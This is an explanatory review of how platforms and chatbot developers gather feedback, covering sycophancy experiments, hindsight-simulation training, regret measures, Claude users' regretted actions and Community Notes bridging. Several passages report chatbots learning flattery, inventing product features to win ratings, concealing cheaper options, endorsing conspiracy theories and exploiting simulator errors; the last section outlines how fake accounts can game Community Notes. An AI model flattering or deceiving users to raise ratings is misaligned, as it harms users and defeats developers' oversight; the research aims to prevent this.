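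When people had time to think, they rejected hostility aimed at them but kept hostility aimed at their opponents. Showing them hostility toward opponents is hard to call exploitation, since they said they wanted it. But their preference limits what surveys can achieve, because the people under attack aren't asked about other people's feeds. Political loyalty may be unusual in this respect. The audit cites a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group.

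The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The simulation also used people's actual answers, which a platform would have to predict. In a variant, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favoring the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without giving people more tweets from their own side, but it relied on the researchers' judgment as well as the users'.

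### When the text shapes the verdict

Chatbot developers have been asking people what they prefer all along, since the comparisons in RLHF are preferences that raters state right after reading the responses. A company that replaces thumbs-ups with survey questions is therefore moving back towards ordinary RLHF, with users instead of paid raters.

Predicting the survey answers is harder for a chatbot than for a feed. Meta's model can use other people's reactions to a video, including their complaints, but a chatbot's response is usually new, so nobody else has reacted to it.

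Recommender systems and language models can be trained in much the same way. For Kuaishou's video recommender, Li and colleagues adapted direct preference optimization, a method for fine-tuning language models on pairs of better and worse answers, and took their pairs from survey responses. Kuaishou's model only reorders videos, but a chatbot trained this way could learn to earn better survey responses without giving better advice.

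Flattery is one way to do this. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, first posted in 2025) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed the poster's actions or agreed with the forum. One of these experiments also varied the reply's warmth, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

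In the third experiment, participants spent eight rounds talking to a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
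|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I am willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The response was of high quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would use this adviser again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair, meaning readiness to apologize, improve the situation or change one's own behavior, fell by 28%, 21% and 10% in relative terms. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the imagined dispute, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one. Yet participants in the first and third experiments trusted the sycophantic version more, rating it 6% to 8% higher for competence and 6% to 9% higher for integrity.

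In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues had participants write down their impressions of the chatbot before rating it, and many described the flattering versions as objective or fair. They seem to have been giving their considered opinion, but the chatbot had helped to form it. In the two-selves model, a survey is valuable because the reflective self answers it. But that self can judge only from the information it has, and a sycophantic adviser leaves out relevant information. The flattering replies in the study were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

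Self-image makes this worse than it is in a feed. People like to think they are decent, and a reply that confirms this is pleasant to read and requires nothing of them. When participants knew that a reply came from an AI, they trusted it less than when they thought a human had written the same reply, but it influenced them just as much.

The experiments had no neutral condition. They compared an adviser that took the user's side with one that disapproved, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect dislike of the critic. In the live chats, no outsider judged who had been at fault. Some participants may have been right not to apologize, and a chatbot instructed to find them unjustified would have been giving bad advice. The imagined disputes avoid this second problem, and the effects there were larger.

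Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, but a company that did would be rewarding the chatbot for taking the user's side.

### Which question should a chatbot company ask?

A better question might help. The four wordings below have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Question | Evidence from feeds and apps | Evidence from sycophantic advice |
|---|---|---|
| Did you like this? | TikTok and Kuaishou tested close variants in live feeds | Ratings of quality favored flattery |
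| Was it worth your time? | Meta compared it with other questions but did not report ranking by it | Not asked |
| Do you want more of this? | Meta tested its return question live, and the Twitter audit simulated a feed | Willingness to use the adviser again favored flattery |
| Did it help you reach your goal? | Hinge asks a similar question, with no published test in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's account | Not asked |

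Meta's results suggest that asking people whether they want more is the best choice, but Cheng and colleagues' results suggest it is the worst. In all three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery raised people's willingness to use the adviser again more than it raised their rating of the response. Asking about future use does not make people think harder about advice they already believe was good.

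Asking users whether something was worth their time reminds them that they could have done something else. This suits a feed, where the usual complaint is wasted time. It works less well for a chatbot, because bad advice may take only a minute to read, and a user who believes it will think the minute well spent.

Asking users about their goals comes closest to measuring what a chatbot is for. The dating app Hinge does something like this with its "We Met" feature, which asks people how a date went. The Knight-Georgetown Institute presents it as a promising model. The answers are useful largely because Hinge asks after the date, when the user has met the other person and no longer has to rely on a profile.

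A chatbot that asked the same question at the end of a conversation would lose that advantage. Someone who wanted to settle a quarrel with a friend, and now feels sure that the friend should apologize, would probably say that the chatbot had helped. They could give a more useful answer a few weeks later, when they know whether the friend is still speaking to them. In simulated shopping, too, satisfaction can rise while customers end up with worse purchases.

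## Does measuring regret after the outcome prevent exploitation?

Someone who buys a television on a chatbot's advice can judge that advice better after using the television than by rereading the conversation. If the company waits until then to ask for a rating, promising features that the television lacks does little to raise the chatbot's rating. Experiments with simple purchases support this. Waiting works less well when people never find out that a chatbot misled them, and evidence from real conversations suggests that this is common.

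### Two meanings of regret

A person who watches videos until two in the morning and wishes the next day that they had gone to bed feels regret. Decision-theoretic regret is instead a calculated quantity, the gap between the value of the best option available and the value of the option someone took. A shopper who pays $500 for a television when a $400 one would have suited them equally well has a decision-theoretic regret of $100, even if they love the television and never hear of the cheaper one.

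Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, train models to minimize decision-theoretic regret. Their method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It scores each step of an answer by

$$\text{Reg}(q, o) = V^{*}(q) - Q^{\mu}(q, o)$$

Here $q$ is the text so far and $o$ is the next step. $V^{*}(q)$ is the value of the best possible continuation, and $Q^{\mu}(q,o)$ is the value of taking step $o$ and then continuing as the model that wrote the answer would. Suppose the best continuation of a half-finished mathematical solution is worth 0.9, and the step the model took leads on average to a result worth 0.6. The regret of that step is then 0.3. Training makes steps with lower regret more likely.

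RePO does not require anyone to look back on an outcome. Kim and colleagues trained on about 16,000 synthetic preference pairs and, for mathematics, on about 69,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong solution. RePO beat direct preference optimization on most benchmarks. On one set of school mathematics problems, the smaller of two Qwen models solved 80.5% after RePO and 77.3% after direct preference optimization. These gains are useful, but they are not evidence about manipulation.

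RePO could even preserve the problem that hindsight feedback is meant to solve. Kim and colleagues argue that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will turn out and what the writer could have done instead, and RePO builds this habit into its training objective. A sales pitch works by changing what people expect to happen, so a method that models raters' expectations faithfully will copy any distortions in them.

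### What YouTube viewers reported regretting

For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tried to measure experienced regret in a feed by offering volunteers a browser extension for reporting YouTube videos they regretted watching. By May 2021, 37,380 people had installed it, and 1,662 of them had sent 3,362 reports. The reported videos included false claims about Covid-19 and election fraud, and a sexualized parody of *Toy Story*.

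YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos. Mozilla presents this as evidence against the recommendation algorithm, but it is roughly the share one would expect if recommended videos were no worse than others, because YouTube has said that recommendations drive at least 70% of watch time. Volunteers were also 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. This is stronger evidence, though some of the gap may arise because people who search for a video have a better idea of what they will get.

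The reports can't show how often ordinary viewers feel regret, because volunteers chose whether to take part and what to report. People who install a tool for reporting regrets are probably unusual, and only about 4% of them used it. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined and acknowledges that volunteers may have understood it differently. The researchers excluded two people who filed 231 and 109 reports, far more than anyone else. Volunteers filed reports from the video's own page, so many reports probably record a first reaction rather than a later judgment.

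The reports also miss the viewers a video misled most. One volunteer evidently recognized that a video's story about a congresswoman and voter fraud was unfounded, and reported it. A viewer who believed the story would have had no reason to report the video.

Still, measuring regret can reveal problems that other measures miss. Research assistants reviewed about a third of the reports and judged that only 12% of the videos broke YouTube's guidelines or were unfit to recommend under them. Enforcing those guidelines would not have affected the other 88%. The reported videos also gained 70% more views per day than other videos the volunteers watched, so a ranking system based on views would have favored them.

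A platform could get a fairer measure by asking a random sample of users the next day whether they were glad they had spent the time. It would then have to work out which of perhaps a hundred videos caused any regret. Pinterest has the same difficulty working out which image brought a user back.

### How hindsight simulation works

Bad outcomes are easier to trace to a chatbot's advice when it helps with one decision at a time. *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes training on feedback given after seeing a decision's outcome. A language model simulates the outcomes, so nobody has to wait for real ones or suffer them.

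The method rests on a distinction between two ways of valuing a conversation:

$$\text{foresight value} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[\,U(s, z)\,] \qquad\qquad \text{hindsight value} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[\,U(s, z)\,]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as whether a television has the 8K picture a user wants. The user's state of mind after the conversation is $z$, and $U(s,z)$ is how well the user can expect to do by acting on it. The formulas differ only in where $s$ comes from, which is the user's beliefs, $b$, as shaped by the conversation, for the foresight value, and a simulator, $P$, that is not given the conversation, for the hindsight value.

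Suppose a television has a 10% chance of having an 8K picture. A user who buys it gains 1 point if it does and loses 1 point if it doesn't. If the chatbot is honest about the chance, the user buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If the chatbot persuades the user that the chance is 90%, the user buys the television expecting to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points, which is the foresight value. The hindsight value, based on the true chance, is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Training on hindsight therefore penalizes a lie that training on foresight would reward.

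The conversation still affects the hindsight value, but only through what the user goes on to do. The simulator's prediction about the television may be wrong, but exaggerating the television's features cannot change it, because the sales talk is not part of the simulator's input. This removes the incentive to raise false expectations.

The rater sees the conversation as well as the outcome, so a charming chatbot may still get some credit for its manner. But if the chatbot made a false promise, the rater also sees the evidence that it was false.

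### High ratings for bad purchases

Liang and colleagues tested this with two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the users and outcomes and rated the conversations. For each task, they collected 11,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and generated another 1,200 examples for testing.

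Each shopping scenario offered three products. The user had a firm requirement and sometimes also wanted the lowest price. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the user had to ask about them. The researchers scored the result as follows:

$$U = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the user buys a product that misses the requirement} \\ 0 & \text{if the user buys nothing} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{if the user buys a suitable product} \end{cases}$$

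A user who pays $500 when a $400 product would have met the requirement scores 400/500 = 0.8. Buying the $400 product would have scored 1. Either purchase is better than buying nothing, which is better than buying the wrong product.

The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B. Satisfaction and utility both run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | When the rater judged | Satisfaction | Utility |
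|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimization | Right after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimization | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. Average utility reached −0.71, which is possible only if at least 71% of users bought something that missed their requirement, yet most users gave the chatbot the highest possible rating. In one test, a user wanted the cheapest television with an 8K picture. The chatbot said a $1,010 model had 8K, although it had no information about that model's resolution, and the user bought it. The version trained on hindsight correctly recommended the cheapest 8K model, at $1,438.

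A utility of 0.18 is modest, although no chatbot could have averaged 1 because some scenarios offered nothing suitable. The improvement over immediate feedback is large under both training methods, and the restaurant and course chatbots showed the same pattern.

The shopping training also affected honesty on other subjects. Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 on a group of tests for invented information before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight training. Learning to describe televisions accurately may therefore make a chatbot somewhat more truthful about other things, though the models were small and the tests were narrow.

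### Would people return what they bought?

Liang and colleagues then gave 200 people in the United States a shopping task. Half used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on hindsight. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the chatbot. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and chose to keep or return it. The researchers counted a return as regret. All participants rated the chatbot again.

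| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that asked for ratings only at the end of the conversation would have found almost no difference between the two chatbots, but ratings collected again after the outcome differed by more than a point.

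This is good evidence that hindsight training produced a more honest shopping assistant, but the setting made regret unusually easy to measure. The researchers gave participants the requirement and then told them truthfully whether the product met it. Nobody spent their own money, so returning a product cost nothing. People seeking advice usually have several goals, and usually nobody tells them afterward whether they got what they needed.

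People who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that talked every customer out of buying would have a regret rate of zero, even if some had missed the product they wanted. The regret rate alone would be a poor reward because it would give this chatbot the best possible score even though its utility would be zero.

### What Claude's users regretted

Sharma and colleagues compared thumbs-ups for potentially harmful conversations with the average, and also looked at how the ratings differed when the harm seemed to have occurred. The table covers their separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations.

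| Kind of harm | Thumbs-up rate when the conversation could cause it | Thumbs-up rate when there were signs that it had |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments adopted from Claude | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions against the user's values | Above average | Well below average |

Many of the regretted actions were messages that Claude had drafted and people had sent to a partner, relative or former partner. These people came back to say that the message had gone badly or that "it wasn't me". Their low ratings fit the theory behind hindsight feedback, that people who approve of advice when they get it may think differently after acting on it.

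The result is partly circular, though. Sharma and colleagues counted expressions of regret among the signs that such harm had occurred, and people who have just expressed regret will naturally give low ratings. The low rates show that ratings can reflect regret when people come back to express it, but not how often harm leads to regret.

False beliefs are more worrying because acting on them did not lower the later ratings. Some users cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most still believed the theories. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample. That is more than twice the rate of signs that users had acted against their values (0.018%), a harm that did lower the ratings. Both figures cover only cases visible in the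 text.

Both figures are probably too low because the researchers examined each conversation separately, and someone who regrets a message a week later has little reason to reopen the conversation and say so. It is also hard to infer what caused the ratings, because people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a better answer. The language models that did the classifying sometimes made mistakes.

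Sharma and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary reward model would discourage these conversations. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited Claude to take over the user's judgment, for instance by asking it what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each, and the researchers picked the one that scored best on a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking from more replies barely changed how often the chosen reply took over the user's judgment.

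This result is better than the thumbs-up data would suggest, since a reward model that matched users' preferences should have increased the share. But it also means standard training offers little protection. The test used conversations selected to cause trouble, and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent, so the true effect could be somewhat different.

### Following advice without feeling better

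Hindsight feedback matters most if people act on chatbots' advice, and they seem to. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the United Kingdom talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They randomly assigned most to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group to discuss hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. More than 60% followed the advice even when the stakes were high.

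The advice did not make people measurably happier than talking about hobbies. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference in a combined well-being score was −0.02 (95% credible interval −0.07 to 0.04). Giving the chatbot personal information about the user improved well-being slightly, but not beyond the level of the hobby group.

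A single conversation may be too short to affect well-being for weeks. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether both kinds of conversation helped. The researchers filtered out harmful replies, so the results are a poor guide to the effects of bad advice.

Participants in the trial also rated whether the advice they followed had made them feel better. A company that wanted hindsight ratings from real users would ask a similar question. People who had followed the advice scored it about 1 point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. But the gap was almost the same for advice on personal problems (1.00 points) as for the hobby group (0.98). If the ratings measured how much the advice had helped with a serious problem, the gap should probably have been larger for personal problems.

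One explanation is that people who put effort into following advice persuade themselves that it was worthwhile. Another is that motivated people are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Luettgau and colleagues could not separate these explanations because participants chose whether to follow the advice.

If following advice does raise the later rating by itself, a chatbot could exploit this. Getting 80% of users to follow its advice instead of 60% would add 0.2 points to the average rating, even if the advice were no better. Flattery might help persuade them. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery, although this too is only a correlation.

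### Deceptions that people never discover

People have no reason to regret a deception they never discover, so hindsight training can leave such deceptions in place. In one test by Liang and colleagues, a user wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The user bought the $950 dishwasher, which did have adjustable racks.

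This user would be satisfied before and after the purchase. The purchase scores 770/950, or about 0.81, on the utility measure, which therefore captures a loss that the user cannot notice. Decision-theoretic regret is useful here because it compares the purchase with the product the chatbot concealed.

Liang and colleagues attribute the failure to partial hindsight, in which the rater learns only about the product the user bought. They also tried oracle hindsight, in which the rater gets full information, and satisfaction then closely matched utility. A shop can give raters this information for products in its own catalog.

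It is much harder to correct the beliefs of someone whom a chatbot has convinced that their colleagues are plotting against them. Nobody has a complete list of the facts, and the person may treat any correction as part of the plot. Waiting longer for a rating will not help. The company needs someone other than the user to check whether the chatbot's claims were true.

### When the later judgment is also open to influence

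A chatbot that people use every day can keep influencing them after it gives advice and before they rate it. In the sycophancy experiments, flattery made people more certain that they were in the right. Someone that certain may blame the friend when a friendship ends, and would then rate the advice highly even after seeing the bad outcome, just as Bob approved of his own conversion to conspiracy theories.

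The standard people use to judge an outcome can change as well. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, cites research by Ibrahim and colleagues in which repeated exposure to sycophantic advice affected how satisfied people were with their social lives. If a chatbot changes what someone expects from their friends, that person's later judgment of whether its advice helped is not independent of the chatbot's influence.

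Companies can reduce this problem by relying less on feelings and more on events. Returning a product takes some effort, so a return is stronger evidence of regret than a low rating. But events can also be ambiguous. If a user's relationship ends, the chatbot may have given terrible advice, or it may have helped the user leave a partner who was hurting them.

### Good advice that turns out badly

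People also regret sound decisions that turn out badly. Suppose a chatbot advises someone on whether to take a new job. The job has a 70% chance of working out, which would be worth 10 points to them, and a 30% chance of going wrong, which would be worth -5. Staying is worth 0. Taking the job is worth 5.5 points on average, but 30% of the people who take it will regret it. Those who stay will rarely know what they missed, so a chatbot rewarded for a low regret rate would tell everyone to stay.

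Rewarding the average value of the outcome solves this example, because the large gains then count as well as the losses. A simulator can also run the same decision many times and show the rater the range of results, so that the rater can judge whether the advice was reasonable from more than a single success or failure.

A company that measures real outcomes also needs a comparison group. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, symptoms of depression or anxiety became clearly worse for about 6% to 8% of participants in every group, including people who had only talked about hobbies. A company that followed up only the people it had advised might have blamed its advice for every such case it found.

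### Late outcomes and unreliable simulators

It may take years to find out whether a degree or a mortgage was a good idea. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a rater can miss by judging early. If each day counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the day before, then the days after day $N$ can contain at most a fraction $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the total possible value. A rater who has seen 30 days can therefore be missing at most 4% if $\gamma = 0.9$, but up to 73% if $\gamma = 0.99$. A month is long enough to judge a restaurant or a vacuum cleaner, but too short to judge a career.

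Simulation avoids the wait but makes training depend on the simulator's accuracy. Liang and colleagues tested this dependence by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model. Under reinforcement learning, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. In another check, the large model's choice between two shops matched the majority choice of human participants in all ten scenarios. Both results are encouraging, but it is much easier to predict whether someone will be happy with a television that lacks the feature they asked for than to predict how a family argument will end.

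Even if a simulator's input excludes the chatbot's sales talk, the simulator can have errors that the chatbot learns to exploit. Suppose it overestimates how well things turn out when people confront their boss. Training would then push the chatbot to recommend confrontation even when that is bad advice, without rewarding it for lying about the likely result.

The conversation and the simulator are also no longer separate when the chatbot writes what the user sends. To simulate the outcome of a purchase, the simulator needs only the user's choice of product as input. But if the chatbot drafts a letter to a landlord, the simulator needs the text of the letter to predict the landlord's reply. The chatbot can then learn to write letters that lead the simulator to predict a good reply, whether or not they would work on a landlord. Claude had drafted the messages that its users regretted sending,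 so hindsight simulation would be easiest to exploit in one of the situations where people most need it.

Developers could look for such errors by comparing simulated outcomes with real ones. Luettgau and colleagues got follow-up answers from about 95% of their participants after two to three weeks, but they used a research panel, and ordinary users would respond far less often. Still, a few thousand real outcomes from a random sample could show which kinds of advice turn out worse than the simulator predicts.

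## How does bridging-based ranking work, and can raters game it?

Likes, survey answers and expressions of regret each record one person's judgment, and people tend to approve of whatever favors their own side. In the Twitter audit, users wanted fewer attacks on their own side but about as many on their opponents. Bridging discounts approval that comes from pleasing one side. On X, it has picked out fact-checks that people of different political views find helpful. But most proposed fact-checks never appear, and fewer than ten coordinated accounts could sometimes manipulate the core formula.

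### Rewarding what both sides like

Ovadya (2022) argued in *Bridging-Based Ranking* that a ranking system affects what people write as well as what they read, because attention can bring money, status and power. Politicians who get more attention by attacking their opponents have a reason to keep doing it. A chronological feed would not remove that reason, and it would reward whoever posts most. Letting users choose their own ranking would barely change what writers gain from being divisive. Ovadya proposed rewarding posts that diverse audiences respond to positively, even when the topic is divisive.

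If a platform recommends whatever similar users liked, a post can reach the top of someone's feed even if everyone else hates it. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) call this a "bias toward division" in *Bridging Systems*. One remedy they discuss is to look for diverse approval, meaning approval from people who would normally disagree with the author. These people don't have to agree with the post; a conservative might find a liberal's argument fair and worth reading without being convinced.

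Bridging is different from showing people more posts from the other side, which Ovadya and Thorburn warn can make relations worse. The Knight-Georgetown Institute lists Sparkable and Dailymotion as examples of bridging, but only Sparkable fits this definition. It gives more visibility to posts that get high ratings from users who have disagreed before. Dailymotion announced a feed that adds videos with a strong or different opinion on topics the user already enjoys, whether or not the user is likely to approve of those videos.

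### How Community Notes scores a note

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) launched in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they think are misleading, usually with links to sources. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note publicly only if enough raters with different points of view find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced or tested similar programs. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) proposes letting language models write notes too.

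Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm. It predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives to note $n$ as a sum of four terms:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

- $\mu$ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- $i_u$ is the rater intercept. It is high for lenient raters and low for harsh ones.
- $f_u f_n$ is the rater factor times the note factor. The rater factor places a person on a scale of viewpoints, and the note factor gives the end of the scale that the note appeals to. If the two have the same sign, the predicted rating goes up.
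- $i_n$ is the note intercept, the part of a note's support that leniency and shared viewpoint don't explain. This is the bridging score.

Raters do not have to state their politics. The algorithm starts from the ratings alone and adjusts all the numbers together until the predictions fit, so people who rate notes alike end up with similar factors. It looks for the numbers that minimize

$$\sum_{u,n} \Big[ e_{un}^2 + a\,(\mu^2 + i_n^2 + i_u^2) + b\,(f_n^2 + f_u^2) \Big]$$

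where $e_{un}$ is the actual rating minus the predicted one and the sum covers every rating given. The terms with the weights $a$ and $b$ are regularization, a penalty on large numbers that stops the algorithm from reading too much into a few ratings. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the weights as 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors. Since a large intercept costs more than a large factor, the algorithm attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can.

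Community Notes uses matrix factorization, a technique recommender systems have long used to predict which films a person will enjoy. A film service uses the factors to work out what suits a particular viewer, while Community Notes sets them aside and uses what remains as a single score for everyone.

### A note that wins by popularity and loses by bridging

Suppose 90% of raters belong to one camp, with a rater factor of −1, and 10% to another, with a factor of +1. To keep the arithmetic simple, we leave out regularization and set the overall mean and the rater intercepts to zero.

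| | Large camp rating it helpful | Small camp rating it helpful | Raw approval | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.8 |
| Note C | 100% | 40% | 94% | −0.3 | 0.7 |

Finding the two note terms amounts to drawing a straight line on a graph, with the rater factor along the bottom and approval up the side. The line's slope is the note factor, and its height where the rater factor is zero is the intercept. Note B's line is flat at 0.8. Note C's line falls from 1.0 at a rater factor of −1 to 0.4 at +1, so its intercept is 0.7.

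Note C ranks first by popularity, but note B ranks first by bridging. Camp size affects raw approval but not the intercept, because the line has to pass through both camps' points regardless of how many raters each camp has. Here the intercept is the average of the two camps' approval rates.

An average can still be fairly high when one camp rejects a note completely. A note that everyone in one camp likes and nobody in the other does would get 0.5, while a note that 45% of each camp like would get 0.45. X's rules partly deal with this. Truong and colleagues describe the basic test as an intercept above 0.4 and a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5. The one-sided note would fail because its factor is exactly 0.5 in size. X would calculate lower intercepts than those in this example, because its overall mean (about 0.17), the rater intercepts and the regularization all take up some of a note's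 support.

### Accurate notes that arrive late or never

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested the algorithm's choices in an early survey experiment. The selected notes reduced agreement with the misleading claims about as much as journalists' fact-checks did, and people of different political affiliations found them helpful. The algorithm did better on these measures than an earlier rule that required 84% of ratings to be favorable.

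On Twitter itself, people who saw a note were less likely to share the post, and reposts fell by as much as 34%, according to the summary in *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025). Later work, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), also found that posts got less engagement after a note appeared, and that reposts fell more when the note came soon after the post. The finding about speed is a correlation, but it makes sense because a note can't prevent sharing that has already happened.

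Most notes don't appear. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, counted 1.85 million notes written on X up to January 2025. Only 7.9% had the status "helpful" and 4.0% "not helpful", and the other 88.1% still needed more ratings. Published notes took an average of 26 hours to appear, according to figures that Truong and colleagues cite, and attention to most posts has peaked by then. Meta publishes only about 6% of its notes.

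Some unpublished notes should stay unpublished, because they are wrong or the post didn't need one. But Truong and colleagues also cite an analysis in which 74% of misleading posts on X that had an accurate note never displayed it. Writers may be losing patience, since the share of new writers still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024.

Truong and colleagues tested how many helpful notes the algorithm misses by running X's public code on artificial ratings of notes whose helpfulness they had set themselves. They used 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, averaging about 92 ratings per note. Even with honest raters, the algorithm typically left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished. In another test, where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3%. Note quality also varied less in that test, but the shortage of ratings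 in the first test probably explains much of the difference.

Waiting for cross-party support can make a system slow, and the algorithm still published some notes that fell short of the standard. In the basic simulation this did little harm, because the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones that should have appeared. When notes were strongly partisan, though, almost 80% of the published ones were below the standard.

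### Bridging in a news feed

Ranking a whole feed this way is harder, because a feed contains far more than fact-checks. Ovadya and Thorburn worry about "bridging-bait", such as puppy videos that everyone likes but do nothing for political debate. Facebook seems to have tried a version for comments, moving up those that got positive reactions from a diverse audience. Stray told Hendrix that leaked Facebook documents support treating such diversity as a sign of quality. Thorburn and Ovadya wrote in Nieman Lab that leaked papers suggest bridging improved users' experience, but neither account gives figures.

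*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent test. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to keep their normal Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or to see one of five alternatives through a browser extension, over six months around the 2024 presidential election. They measured affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

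| Feed | What the extension did | Change in polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | no clear change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | no clear change |
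| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that both parties should like | no clear change |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

The combined effect narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's long-run growth of 0.6 points a year in the United States, which makes the effect equivalent to reversing roughly two and a half years of growth. The change is small, and polarization was only one of ten main outcomes. The feeds had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side or well-being.

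Only the Diverse Approval feed tested bridging in the sense of approval from both sides. The two feeds with "bridging" in their names scored the content of posts without checking who liked them. Diverse Approval lowered polarization in the sample, but not by enough to rule out chance. It significantly reduced time spent on X, while the other four feeds appeared to increase it. It made no clear difference to time spent on Facebook or Reddit.

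These results give little support to bridging as a way to rank feeds, but the experiment made it hard for bridging to show a benefit. The Diverse Approval group had 1,433 people, too few to detect a very small effect reliably. The feed relied on a language model's predictions of which posts average Republicans and Democrats would value, not on actual approval from either side. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones. It also couldn't change what people wrote, which was the main benefit Ovadya hoped for.

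Some of the changes made the platforms less pleasant to use. Across all five feeds, an index of positive experiences fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the drop, perhaps because they replaced posts that people valued with posts from strangers. One of them was also one of the two feeds that clearly reduced polarization.

### How fake disagreement can publish a note

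An attacker can game a popularity rule with enough accounts to outvote everyone else, but under bridging those accounts must also appear to disagree with each other. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes for X's owner xAI, showed how an attacker could create that appearance.

The attacker first gives each account a false rating history. X publishes its code and ratings, so the attacker can train a small model to predict a note's intercept and factor from its text. An account posing as a left-winger then rates existing notes as the formula predicts a left-winger would. In a simulation, 100 accounts that rated 100 notes each got rater factors spread from −0.4 to 0.4. All the accounts then rate the target note as helpful, and the algorithm treats this as agreement between opponents.

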